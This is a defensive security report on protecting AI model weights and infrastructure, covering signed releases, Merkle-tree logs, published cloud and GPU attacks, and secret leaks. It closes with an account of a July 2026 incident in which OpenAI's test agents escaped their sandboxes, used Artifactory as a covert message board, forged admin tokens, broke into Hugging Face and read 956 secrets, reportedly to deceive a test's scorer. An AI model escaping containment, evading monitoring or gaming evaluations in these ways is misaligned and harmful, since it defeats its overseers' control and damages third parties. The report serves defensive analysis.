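4. The release team signs a fresh record before the old one expires, even if the model hasn't changed.

Developers sometimes need to go back to an older model because a new one is faulty. The release team can then sign a new release, such as release 13, that approves version 3 again. Servers accept it because the release number still goes up, and the log records who made the decision. An attacker who wants to reinstate version 3 needs the release team's authority, not just permission to write files.

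A newly installed server has no stored information about earlier releases, so it depends on a record's expiry date to detect an outdated model. If records expire after a week, an attacker can give the server last week's model but not last year's. Shorter expiry periods reduce this window but make the service more likely to stop if the signing system fails.

Sigstore protects its own keys with a similar system, The Update Framework (TUF). TUF can detect when someone supplies out-of-date keys and can require several key holders, such as three of five, to approve a change.

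### From a hash chain to a Merkle tree

Signatures and release records accumulate in logs, and an attacker who can edit a log can hide what he did. The simplest way to make edits detectable is a hash chain. The first entry's hash covers that entry, and each later hash covers one entry together with the hash before it. Writing H for the hash function and "+" for joining two pieces of data:

- chain₁ = H(entry₁)
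- chain₂ = H(chain₁ + entry₂)
- chain₃ = H(chain₂ + entry₃), and so on up to chain₈

If someone changes entry 3, chain₃ changes, and so does every value up to chain₈. Anyone who saved the original chain₈ can detect the edit by recomputing the chain. If nobody saved it, the attacker can recalculate the values and leave a log that looks consistent.

A hash chain is slow to check. To prove that entry 3 belongs to a log of a billion entries, the operator has to supply nearly a billion later entries or their hashes. A Merkle tree solves this by combining hashes in pairs. For eight entries with hashes h1 to h8, it looks like this:

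```
                    Root
            P                   Q
        A       B           C       D
      h1 h2   h3 h4       h5 h6   h7 h8
```

Each letter is the hash of the two values below it, so B = H(h3 + h4), P = H(A + B) and Root = H(P + Q). Changing any entry changes every value above it, including the root.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree. Suppose an inference server has the root and wants to confirm that the log contains entry 3, the signature of the model it is about to load. The log sends three hashes: h4, A and Q. The server then does the following:

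1. It hashes entry 3 to get h3, and combines it with h4 to get B.
2. It combines A with B to get P.
3. It combines P with Q, and checks that the result equals the root.

The proof works because nobody can find a false entry that leads to the same root. Real systems also mark entries and pairs differently before hashing them, so nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

Each additional level doubles the number of entries but adds only one hash to the proof. A proof for a log of eight (2³) entries therefore takes three hashes, and one for a billion entries (slightly less than 2³⁰) takes about 30, or 960 bytes.

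| Entries in the log | Hashes to check an early entry in a chain | Hashes in a Merkle inclusion proof |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Up to 8 | 3 |
| 1,000 | Up to 1,000 | About 10 |
| 1 million | Up to 1 million | About 20 |
| 1 billion | Up to 1 billion | About 30 |

Sharif's draft uses the same structure for training data. In his example of 15 million documents, a developer needs at most 24 hashes to prove that one document was included, without revealing the others. But the developer can't use a short proof of this kind to show that a poisoned document was absent.

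A consistency proof shows that a log has grown without any change to its older entries. Suppose an auditor saved the root when the log had six entries. That root was H(P + C), where P is the hash covering entries 1 to 4 and C is the hash covering entries 5 and 6. The log now has eight entries, and the operator sends the auditor P, C and D, the hash covering entries 7 and 8. The auditor first checks that H(P + C) equals the old root. She then computes Q = H(C + D) and checks that H(P + Q) equals the new root. Both calculations use the same P and C, so the first six entries must be the same in both trees. If the operator had changed entry 3, P would be different, and no set of hashes would satisfy both checks. For a log of a billion entries, this proof also takes about 30 hashes.

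### Why a log needs outside witnesses

These proofs let a user check a log against a root, but they don't show that everyone has the same root. A dishonest operator could keep two versions of the log, one with a malicious release and one without. The operator could give the first to an inference server, which would find the release properly recorded, and the second to an auditor, who would find nothing wrong. Both versions would produce valid inclusion and consistency proofs, so the server and auditor could discover the deception only by comparing roots.

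Sigstore's threat model relies on several independent monitors that compare the log's root hashes with each other. If an attacker controls the log and all its monitors, the attacker can show different users different versions of the log and nobody will report it.

Another approach is to have outside witnesses sign each new root after checking that it is consistent with the last one they signed. A server then accepts a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. If three of five witnesses must sign, the operator needs only one dishonest witness to get two conflicting versions of the log accepted. The dishonest witness signs both versions, two honest witnesses see and sign the first, and the other two sign the second. If four must sign, the operator needs three dishonest witnesses. In general, with n witnesses and k required signatures, the operator needs at least 2k − n dishonest witnesses.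 But requiring four of five signatures also means that servers cannot accept new roots when two witnesses are offline.

Witnesses need only the roots and the short proofs, not the entries. An AI developer could therefore ask a university, an auditor or even a competitor to witness its private log without revealing the contents.

Someone also has to read the log entries. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* presents the log partly as protection against a rogue insider who releases a model in the company's name. The insider can still sign the model, but doing so creates an entry that the company can notice, for example if its monitor shows 13 releases in a month when the release team made only 12. Sigstore leaves this monitoring to the owners of the signing identities.

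### Events that nobody logged

A tamper-evident log protects entries after someone has written them, but it can't show that an entry was true or reveal an event that was never logged. If an administrator copies a checkpoint through a management connection that keeps no records, the log will remain complete, consistent and correctly witnessed, with no trace of the copy.

Developers can get around this limit for signatures by having clients reject any that aren't logged. Sigstore's rules forbid clients from trusting a certificate that isn't in the log, and PyPI rejects attestations without inclusion proofs from both Sigstore logs. An attacker who wants anyone to accept an altered model therefore has to log its signature, which leaves evidence.

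Reading a checkpoint is different because a thief doesn't need anyone to accept his copy. A developer could apply the same principle by having the key management service unwrap a checkpoint's data key only after receiving proof that the request is in the log. Anyone decrypting the file would then have to leave an entry first. The log wouldn't record an attacker who reads weights that a serving program has already decrypted. To find him, the security team has to compare the log with other systems' records, such as how much data left each machine.

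## What tests and scans by security researchers have found

A researcher can test tenant isolation by opening an ordinary account on a shared service and trying to reach other customers' data. Outsiders can't do this inside a frontier developer's private cluster, so most public tests involve companies that host other people's models, or hardware that researchers have bought or rented. The hosting companies use containers, Kubernetes and NVIDIA accelerators, as many AI developers do, so a flaw found in one of those components at one company can affect many others.

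### Three AI hosting services in 2024

AI hosting services run models that their customers upload. Some popular model formats can contain code that runs when the model loads, so a customer who can upload a model can often run any program. Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, exploited this in tests it published in 2024. It began with Hugging Face, a large public library of models. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* covers Replicate, a similar service, and its *SAPwned* covers SAP AI Core, from the German software company SAP.

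| Service | Access Wiz started with | What Wiz reached | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, running customers' models | Permission to upload a model | The cluster permissions of the machine running the model, and secrets that could lead to other customers' models | Joint work on mitigations; Wiz recommended stopping containers from obtaining the machine's identity |
| Hugging Face, building customers' applications | Permission to submit an application | A shared store of container images, which Wiz could read and overwrite | Joint work on mitigations; Wiz recommended requiring a login and narrowing access |
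| Replicate | Permission to upload a model in a container | A queue of prompts and answers shared by many customers | Replicate encrypted its internal traffic and removed some network permissions from customers' containers |
| SAP AI Core | A customer account with basic permissions | Administrator rights over the cluster, private files, and customers' credentials for other clouds | SAP fixed every reported flaw by May 15, 2024 |

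Hugging Face already scanned uploaded models for dangerous code and labeled those that contained it, but it still ran them because many users depended on the risky format. The containers that ran finished applications were well isolated, and Wiz gained little access through them. But Hugging Face built the applications in a separate environment, which could write to the image store that other customers used. An attacker could have replaced another customer's image and waited for the service to run it.

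At Replicate, Wiz could not easily escape its container, which had no credentials for the control plane, and it lacked the password for the queue. However, the container shared its network connection with a neighboring one that had already logged in to the queue, and the traffic between that container and the queue was unencrypted. Wiz tested the flaw on a request from its own second account, not a real customer's, and was able to read the prompt and change the answer. *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, Replicate's own report by nickstenning, describes a full mitigation within 24 hours.

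SAP had relied heavily on a filter that kept customers' jobs off its internal network. Once Wiz got past the filter, it found several services that didn't require a login. One was a set of file stores holding code and training data, sorted by customer. Another could install software on the cluster, which gave Wiz administrator rights. With those rights, Wiz could read the credentials that customers had stored for their accounts at other companies, including AWS, so an attacker could also have reached systems that SAP didn't run.

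SAP took 111 days to repair its service. It fixed the first vulnerability 22 days after Wiz's report, but 12 days later Wiz bypassed the patch using two new flaws. A company that retests only the original attack after a fix could easily miss this kind of bypass.

In all three services, systems inside the network trusted other internal systems too readily. Frontier developers can make the same mistake, but these tests don't show how many have. Wiz presumably has less reason to publish tests that find nothing, so its reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate. It also has a reason to emphasize the danger because it sells cloud security products, some of which Hugging Face began using after the research. However, the companies' fixes confirm that the flaws were real.

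### Flaws in NVIDIA's container software

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit lets a program in a container use the accelerators on its machine. It runs with high privileges outside the container, so a flaw in it can give the program control of the whole machine. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025), a conference talk by two Wiz researchers, describes a flaw that let anyone who supplied a container image access the files of the machine running it. The researchers tested it at two hosting companies before NVIDIA fixed it in version 1.16.2.

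At Replicate, one of the companies, the researchers found a password on the machine and used it to get back into the central queue that Wiz had reached earlier. Replicate had closed one route to the queue, but many customers still shared the queue, so a flaw in someone else's software was enough to expose it again.

At DigitalOcean, the other company, the container escape affected only one machine, but that machine held credentials that worked across a cluster of more than 700 machines. Those credentials gave the researchers access to customers' models, source code and secrets.

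In July 2025, Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* described a second container escape flaw in the same toolkit, which let a malicious container take full control of its host. The flaw affected every version up to 1.17.7, though older versions were vulnerable only in one mode of operation. A developer who had installed version 1.16.2 to fix the first flaw could still have been vulnerable. Wiz reported the second flaw at a hacking contest on May 17, 2025, and NVIDIA published its security bulletin 59 days later. NVIDIA's advisory, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), lists data tampering and information disclosure among the possible results.

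Wiz demonstrated the second flaw on a test machine, not in a live hosting service. It warned that thousands of organizations could be affected, an estimate based on how widely companies use the toolkit. The vulnerable machine doesn't have to be reachable from the internet, because the attack arrives inside the container image. At a frontier developer, a researcher or an AI agent might unknowingly run a malicious image from a public library. A cluster that runs only images signed by the developer's own build service would not start it.

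Both sets of researchers recommend against relying on containers alone and suggest adding a stronger boundary, such as a virtual machine. Updating the toolkit fixes the known flaws, but a second boundary also limits the harm from undiscovered ones.

### Changing a model through its neighbor's memory

Rowhammer attacks change memory cells by rapidly reading their neighbors. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first such attack on a discrete graphics processor, an NVIDIA A6000. They assumed that the attacker and victim took turns on the same processor, with memory error correction switched off.

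Researchers found only eight changed bits in the four memory banks they tested, but in the best case for the attacker, one of them cut an image classifier's accuracy from about 80% to 0.02%. The models they attacked stored each weight in 16 bits, five of which hold an exponent that sets the size of the number. Changing the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a typical weight by 65,536, so a weight of 0.02 becomes about 1,311 and overwhelms the other weights in the calculation.

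All five models were image classifiers, far smaller than a frontier language model. The attack also failed to cause such damage in models that stored each weight in 32 bits, because none of the changed bits fell in the right place. An accuracy loss this large would be obvious to anyone running tests, and the developer could reload the checkpoint. Subtler changes would be harder to notice, but the experiment didn't include them. Checking a signature before loading the model wouldn't detect either kind of change, since the attack happens after loading.

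The researchers and NVIDIA both recommended error correction, which adds one byte to every 16 bytes of data. This is enough to repair one wrong bit and detect two. If three bits are wrong, the system may change the data to another wrong value without detecting the error.

About a year later, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) overcame that defense with a more intense attack on four related NVIDIA accelerators. With error correction off, the A6000 had about 114,000 changed bits per gigabyte, compared with 16 in the 2025 experiment and at most 758 in three attacks published in between. Across the four accelerators, there were 387 places where two bits changed together and two places where three did.

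The researchers then switched on error correction on the A6000 and caused roughly one uncorrectable error an hour. Each error stops every program on the accelerator until someone resets the device. If a reset takes 18 minutes, the accelerator is out of service for nearly a quarter of the time. The researchers also used the remaining errors to turn an unprivileged program into an administrator of the host machine. The attack took under two minutes after four days of preparation.

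The test with error correction on used an A6000 with only one tenant. It showed that an ordinary job could take control of the machine it ran on, but not that one customer could take over another's model. An administrator can look for a sudden rise in corrected errors, but the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand.

The result applies less directly to the accelerators that train the largest models, which generally use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Neither study found any changed bits on the HBM accelerators it tested, though built-in error correction may have hidden some, and a stronger attack might succeed. Lin and colleagues informed NVIDIA in April 2026 and, at its request, withheld their findings until late August, so developers have had little time to respond. In the 2025 paper, the team noted that dividing an accelerator into hardware partitions, or giving one confidential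 virtual machine the whole accelerator, prevents this attack on a neighbor because tenants no longer share a memory bank.

### Physical attacks on confidential computing

Manufacturers of confidential-computing processors assume that nobody is tampering with the hardware. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when someone does, by placing a device between a server's processor and its memory to observe the encrypted traffic. They built the device from second-hand parts for under $1,000, while earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

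The memory encryption on these servers always encrypts the same data in the same place to the same value, so the researchers could learn from repeated values without decrypting the memory directly. On a fully updated Intel server, they extracted a key that certifies the machine's attestation reports. They could then sign reports for a machine with no protection. They also extracted signing keys from a program running in a confidential virtual machine on an AMD server.

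The researchers presented an attestation report from an accelerator in a different computer as their own, and ran programs without protection while passing NVIDIA's check. They didn't break NVIDIA's accelerator itself. One of their targets was dstack, a tool from Phala, the company that employs Yin and Wang.

An operator could use a false report to defeat the key-release process described earlier, receiving a checkpoint's data key on an ordinary machine and decrypting the checkpoint there. Chuang and colleagues didn't test this with a frontier model, but they broke the same kind of check.

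The equipment now fits the budget of an amateur attacker in RAND's classification. Physical access is much harder to get. A technician at a rented data center might have it, but a remote intruder would not. The practical importance of the attack, which The Hacker News (2025) reported in October 2025, therefore depended heavily on who could open the servers.

Intel and AMD do not promise that their products will stop physical attacks of this kind. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel said an update cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors. The researchers suggest that users accept only specific processors known to be in secure buildings, or at least verify that a machine is in a trusted cloud. A developer could add either check to its key-release rule, but it would then have to trust the building's guards and the people who maintain the list of processors, which is some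 of the trust that confidential computing was supposed to remove.

### What the protections cost

Error correction and confidential computing slow work whenever they are on, while checking a model's signature takes time only when a server loads the model. The table compares measurements of the first two with the hashing times calculated earlier.

| Protection | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Memory error correction on an A6000 | Machine-learning programs run 3% to 10% slower; up to 12% less memory bandwidth; about 6.5% of memory used | Measurements by Lin and colleagues in 2025 |
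| Confidential computing on recent NVIDIA accelerators | About 1% to 28% lower serving speed | Measurements by Yin and Wang |
| Hashing a 2 TB model before loading | About 17 minutes with one process, or 50 seconds with 20 | Calculation assuming 2 GB per second for each process |

If a service needs 10,000 accelerators without confidential computing, it would need about 100 more to make up for a 1% loss of speed and nearly 3,900 more for a 28% loss, because 10,000 divided by 0.72 is about 13,900. A developer should therefore measure the slowdown on its own workload before deciding whether it can afford the protection.

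Hashing adds much less overhead. A server that reloads its model once a day and takes 50 seconds to hash it loses about 0.06% of the day. Even the slow check, at 17 minutes, takes only 1.2% of the day, although that may be too long to wait after a crash. Slow storage could make hashing take longer, but delay is a weak reason to skip signature checks.

### Secrets in public code

Scans cover far more systems than hands-on tests but examine each one less closely. GitGuardian, a French company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, scans public commits, which are the changes programmers publish on the code-hosting site GitHub. Its *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28,649,024 new secrets in public commits during 2025, up 34% in a year. That is roughly 15 secrets per thousand commits, based on GitGuardian's total of 1.94 billion public commits.

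About 4.5% of the secrets were for AI services. Briefly's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), a summary of GitGuardian's findings, puts their number at 1,275,105. Comparing the growth rates helps show how much of the increase came from carelessness and how much from there being more code.

| Public activity on GitHub | Change from 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Commits | Up 43% |
| Active developers | Up 33% |
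| All leaked secrets | Up 34% |
| Leaked secrets for AI services | Up 81% |

From 2024 to 2025, commits grew faster than leaked secrets, so the number of leaked secrets per commit fell by about 6%. The number per developer hardly changed. GitGuardian says that the growing number of programmers contributed to the increase in leaked secrets. Most of that increase could therefore have happened without programmers becoming more careless.

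Leaked secrets for AI services are an exception: they rose about 36% per developer. More people were using these services, so more had keys to leak. Most of these keys probably let a thief run a model at someone else's expense, which is far less serious than stealing its weights. In its total, GitGuardian counts a student's chatbot key the same as a key to a company's checkpoint store.

Coding assistants may also contribute. daily.dev (2026), another summary of the report, says that 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked a secret, against a baseline of 1.5%. SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026) gives the same two-to-one ratio for AI assistants in general. But the comparison doesn't show that the assistants caused the difference. More than half of GitHub's active developers made their first public commit in 2025, and beginners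 may both use assistants more often and make more mistakes. A fairer comparison would match programmers by experience and type of project.

GitGuardian also found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI agents to tools and data. Agents often need credentials to use these tools, and copying a key into the configuration file is easier than setting up a secrets manager, but publishing the file then exposes the key.

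According to daily.dev, 64% of the valid secrets that leaked in 2022 had still not been revoked in 2026, which suggests that owners often don't revoke a key after its leak is detected. This percentage covers only valid secrets, so it can't be applied to all 29 million detections from 2025, some of which may be expired keys or harmless examples.

Scans of public code miss secrets in private repositories, chat messages and log files. GitGuardian reports that 32.2% of the internal repositories it examined contained at least one secret, compared with 5.6% of public ones. Programmers may be less careful when they expect only colleagues to see their code. Any employee, agent or intruder who can read a private repository can use the keys in it.

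Frontier developers may do better or worse than that. GitGuardian presumably examined internal code only at companies that let it in, which may differ from an AI developer with a large security team. GitGuardian also earns money by finding secrets, so it benefits from alarming totals. An independent scan of a frontier developer's own repositories that tested whether each key it found was valid and recorded the key's permissions would be much more informative than another count of public leaks.

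### Public models that can run code

Researchers also scan public model libraries for malicious files. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes one scan of Hugging Face, in which 95% of the models flagged as malicious used the machine-learning framework PyTorch and the rest used TensorFlow Keras. About half of the flagged models could hijack objects on a user's device, and about 20% opened a connection that could let an attacker control the device remotely.

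PyTorch models made up 95% of the flagged models, which doesn't mean that 95% of PyTorch models were malicious. Many of the flagged files appear to have come from a South Korean research network, so some may have been security researchers' experiments. A scanner can detect that a file opens a suspicious connection, but it can't determine the uploader's intent.

Developers often save PyTorch models in Python's pickle format, which can run code when a program loads the file. Wiz used a pickle file to get into Hugging Face in 2024. Safetensors, the other leading format on the site, stores a model's numbers without executable code. A developer that wants to compare its own model with a public one can require safetensors, or convert a pickle file in an isolated environment that holds no secrets and has no access to the main cluster.

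Signatures like those on NVIDIA's and IBM's models help only if the user checks the signer before opening the file. With a pickle file, checking afterwards is too late because any code inside it has already run.

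## The July 2026 incident in OpenAI's research environment

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability took over parts of its research environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on August 26. The report is unusually valuable evidence because outsiders can rarely see how access controls fail inside a frontier developer. But it is OpenAI's account of its own mistakes, and outsiders have checked only part of it.

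The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which a model has to find and exploit software flaws. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from OpenAI's other systems and the internet. OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards it applies to customers' models because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells.

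The sandboxes could reach OpenAI's own copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package repository, which OpenAI ran as a package mirror. Agents used it to pass messages between isolated runs and to reach the internet, and they prepared to supply altered software through it.

### One credential for many workloads

Many research workloads logged in to Artifactory with the same credential, which let them upload files as well as download packages. In May, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note there asking for it. Other agents found notes like this and began leaving their own, and Artifactory became a message board connecting runs that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. The shared credential allowed this, so the agents didn't have to exploit a flaw.

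By May 26, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. On June 26, they used a different flaw to turn the shared credential into an administrator token. Within 22 minutes they had created two administrator accounts, and by June 29 they were running code inside Artifactory.

The administrator token involved a new flaw in JFrog's software, so OpenAI had no patch to install. But OpenAI chose to use the shared credential, which gave every agent the same initial access.

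### Two alerts and a restart

On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which respond. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop. OpenAI doesn't give the staff's reasons, but a hacking test produces a lot of activity that looks like an attack, so a real attack is easy to dismiss.

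Around May 26, an internal team watched an agent use the message board and saw agents reach the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists both episodes among the warnings OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

The agents kept working until their traffic overloaded Artifactory late on July 4. While restoring it on July 5, responders found an unauthorized administrator account and software that could run commands. Almost nine days had passed since the agents obtained the administrator token. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement. It also removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the route that had produced the administrator token.

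OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on July 6 and restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7. At 00:06 UTC on July 8, agents reached the internet through the new Artifactory, less than 47 hours after it came online.

When OpenAI resumed testing, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't yet know about the message board or understand its importance, according to OpenAI. The on-call staff had identified it more than a week earlier, on June 27.

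### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents began with credentials that were already public. On July 10, one of them found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that they gave write access, and posted them on the message board. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that agents also used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data.

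On July 11, an agent uploaded a malicious dataset to Hugging Face, whose servers process datasets automatically. A flaw in that system exposed one server's secrets. Working production credentials were on the message board 26 minutes later. That afternoon, agents used another flaw to run commands on a server.

Agents eventually ran code on 41 production workers, the machines that process datasets. OpenAI says they went from running code on a single worker to having administrative and host-level access across multiple clusters in under 13 hours. The access varied by cluster. OpenAI describes the access in one cluster as equivalent to an administrator's, but also as "read-only inventory access", which would let agents see what the cluster contained without changing it. In another, they created a privileged pod (a group of containers that Kubernetes runs together) with access to the host machine's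 files, so they could make changes there.

They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and messaging system, and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent altered a private repository and proposed the change for review, but the change never reached a release.

Hugging Face published its first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on July 16, before it knew whose agents were responsible. The company reported that it had found no tampering with public models, datasets or applications, and that its checks of container images and published packages found them clean. The longer *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) followed on July 27. Its summary, reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), counts about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, or roughly 160 an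 hour. The true number may be higher, because Hugging Face recovered only some of the logs from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets, apparently connected with cybersecurity tests.

One weakness in 2026 was that code on a Hugging Face dataset worker could obtain its machine's temporary credentials. Wiz had found a similar flaw in 2024, when a customer's model at Hugging Face could obtain its machine's cluster permissions. The two flaws were in different services, so Hugging Face may have fixed the problem where Wiz reported it but not everywhere it occurred.

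### A stolen signing key and a substituted image

While some agents were inside Hugging Face, others attacked the rebuilt Artifactory. On July 13 they used another flaw to run code on it and copied the private key it used to sign administrator tokens. They then made their own administrator token, which Artifactory accepted, and used it to list the service's users, groups and permissions.

From July 9, a separate run had been working on Artifactory's store of container images. It got Artifactory to save an image from an outside account under the name of a trusted image used in the tests. Any workload that later requested the trusted image could have received the agents' version and run it automatically.

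OpenAI confirmed that the substitution worked but found no evidence that any workload downloaded or ran the false image. The strength of that finding depends on which logs the investigators used. Agents had administrator access to Artifactory for part of this period, so logs from the machines that run containers would be better evidence than Artifactory's own. OpenAI also says the false image played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face.

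### July 19: cluster-administrator rights and 956 secrets

Six days after the theft of the signing key, agents running on a different unreleased model found a copy of it. Earlier agents had left the key and the code for using it in a part of Artifactory that anyone could read without logging in. The new agents made another administrator token, which Artifactory also accepted.

On the same day, agents used a recently published flaw in the Linux kernel to escape an Artifactory container and take control of the host machine. They then moved through the connected systems and gained cluster-administrator rights, which let them create and control workloads across the cluster. OpenAI said in a talk at the Black Hat security conference that some service accounts had more permissions than they should have (summarized in Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

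OpenAI's report says that the agents gained access to tokens for its cloud secrets service. The report's timeline adds that agents used stolen cloud credentials to list and read 956 secrets, which confirms the figure Axios reported. These included keys for Artifactory and credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 956 still worked, what each one opened or whether any could have led to model weights. It reports no theft of weights and no effect on customer data.

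| Time on July 19 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual identity-related requests linked to Artifactory |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a machine running Artifactory |
| 16:35 | Agents create a privileged pod in OpenAI's cluster |
| 16:48 | An agent creates a new Artifactory administrator account |
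| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |

The first attempts to stop the runs came more than five and a half hours after the alert, and the agents read the secrets in the first half of that time. The alert came at about 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. In the timeline, the agents read the secrets before they took over the host machine, but the main text suggests the reverse. Either the agents had more than one way in or some of the recorded times are approximate.

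On July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages. They also found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and warned Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of them after its own break-in. OpenAI's Artifactory address and the agents' outside storage account also appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. That was how OpenAI learned that its agents had carried out the attack. Three days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident affected OpenAI's data.

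### Why revoking credentials did not end access

OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials on July 5, which removed the access they had at the time. But the sandboxes needed packages, so they could still contact Artifactory, which had more flaws that nobody had found. So the agents could find a new way in without their old credentials.

Some of Artifactory was also open to users who hadn't logged in. On July 9, the rebuilt service issued anonymous access tokens that were valid for a year. Attempts to use these tokens to gain administrator access failed. According to The Hacker News, JFrog said in its release notes that attackers could combine several of the flaws it had fixed into a critical attack if anonymous access was on. The setting is off by default, and JFrog advises against using it in production.

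The stolen signing key was worse, because agents could use it to replace revoked tokens until Artifactory stopped accepting the key. OpenAI didn't know about the theft until after July 19. The agents had also copied the key, and shutting down the run that stole it would still have left it in the cache for the next run to find.

The research model had also trained during the weeks when the message board and the internet route were available. OpenAI found that some of its training had rewarded models for probing their surroundings when the intended tools didn't work. Revoking a credential doesn't remove behavior a model learned in training. Agents running on this model set up a new message board within two days of the restart.

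### Controls that might have broken the chain

The table matches each failure with a control described earlier. The matches are this report's analysis, not findings by OpenAI or its reviewers, and nobody has rerun the incident with these controls in place.

| What failed | What it opened | Control that might have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Many workloads shared one Artifactory credential that could write | A message board between runs, then an administrator token | A separate, short-lived, read-only identity for each run |
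| Artifactory fetched outside content when workloads asked for it | Internet access in May and again in July | A separate fetching program that workloads can't contact |
| Code inside Artifactory could read its signing key | New administrator tokens whenever agents wanted them | A hardware security module, and replacement of the key |
| Artifactory stored an outside image under a trusted name | Possible execution of the agents' code by other workloads | Identifying images by hash, or checking a signature before running them |
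| Containers shared a kernel with a known flaw, and some service accounts had excessive permissions | Control of the host machine, then of the cluster | Virtual machines, fast security updates and narrower service accounts |
| Stolen cloud credentials could read 956 secrets | Keys for other systems, including security tools | Limiting each program to the secrets it uses |
| Responders let the run continue on June 27 | Eight more days of access | A rule that unexplained activity stops the run |

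The second control, a mirror containing only packages that OpenAI had already approved, would probably have made the most difference. The agents needed the internet to attack Hugging Face, and the July 13 attack on Artifactory relied on the service fetching a file from outside. The mirror would have closed both routes, although the agents might have found others. However, researchers would have to wait whenever a job needed a package that wasn't there yet.

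Separate credentials for each run would mainly have helped the responders, who could have seen what each run was doing and cut off only the one they needed to stop. They would have done less to keep agents off the internet. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads in early July, and agents regained internet access within two days.

If a hardware security module had held the signing key, agents that controlled Artifactory could still have used it to sign the first forged token, but they couldn't have copied the key and left it for the July 19 agents. Those agents might still have taken over the cluster by exploiting the kernel flaw.

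Limiting access to secrets would have reduced the damage even after every other control had failed. For example, if the stolen credentials had opened only 20 secrets that one program needed, the agents would have read about 2% of the number of secrets they read.

Stopping the run on June 27 would have preceded the first confirmed code execution inside Artifactory, on June 29. It was also the easiest option, since it required only a decision. But agents in other runs could have used the same credential and flaw, so OpenAI would have had to close the route as well.

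Some controls worked. On July 9, OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked an agent that tried to reach the internet directly, and it reached the internet only through Artifactory. At Hugging Face, a GPT-5.6 agent obtained a worker's credentials, but Kubernetes refused its requests for the cluster's stored secrets because those credentials didn't cover them. Least privilege stopped that agent, while others got further with credentials that had wider permissions.

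### How far outsiders have checked the account

The evidence for the break-in at Hugging Face is fairly strong, because two companies with separate logs found the same credentials and the same outside account. The two published write-ups aren't fully independent, though, because OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's postmortem, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI also let in outside reviewers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by two staff members of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research. It says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions.

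Their review covers June 26 to July 13. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives a narrower period, starting on July 7. Either way, the review ends before July 19, so OpenAI is the only source for the cluster takeover and the 956 secrets. OpenAI says the security company CrowdStrike validated key findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI and its lawyers.

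OpenAI and Hugging Face both described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers. In their outside review, Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents already had a way to produce answers, and broke in mainly to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could deceive it. The review took three people six days, so a longer investigation might revise the explanation further. According to The Decoder, METR has said that a thorough investigation would need to run the models, read complete transcripts and interview staff.

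One case can't show how often such failures happen. ExploitGym was an extreme setting, with models trained to be persistent and tasks that may be impossible. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents doing ordinary research might attack the systems around them much less often. OpenAI says preliminary experiments show that its production software and instructions can cut the tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of the level with simpler instructions. However, Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their own models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios.

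### What OpenAI changed

On July 20, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, required the affected research workloads to use small virtual machines and denied them all outbound network access. It also cut them off from Artifactory and later removed the service from that environment. By July 23 it reported that it had shut down every workload using the research model's family and locked down the weights. On July 29, almost a week after the lockdown, it found and shut down one more checkpoint that was still in use, which shows why a developer needs a complete list of its checkpoints before an emergency.

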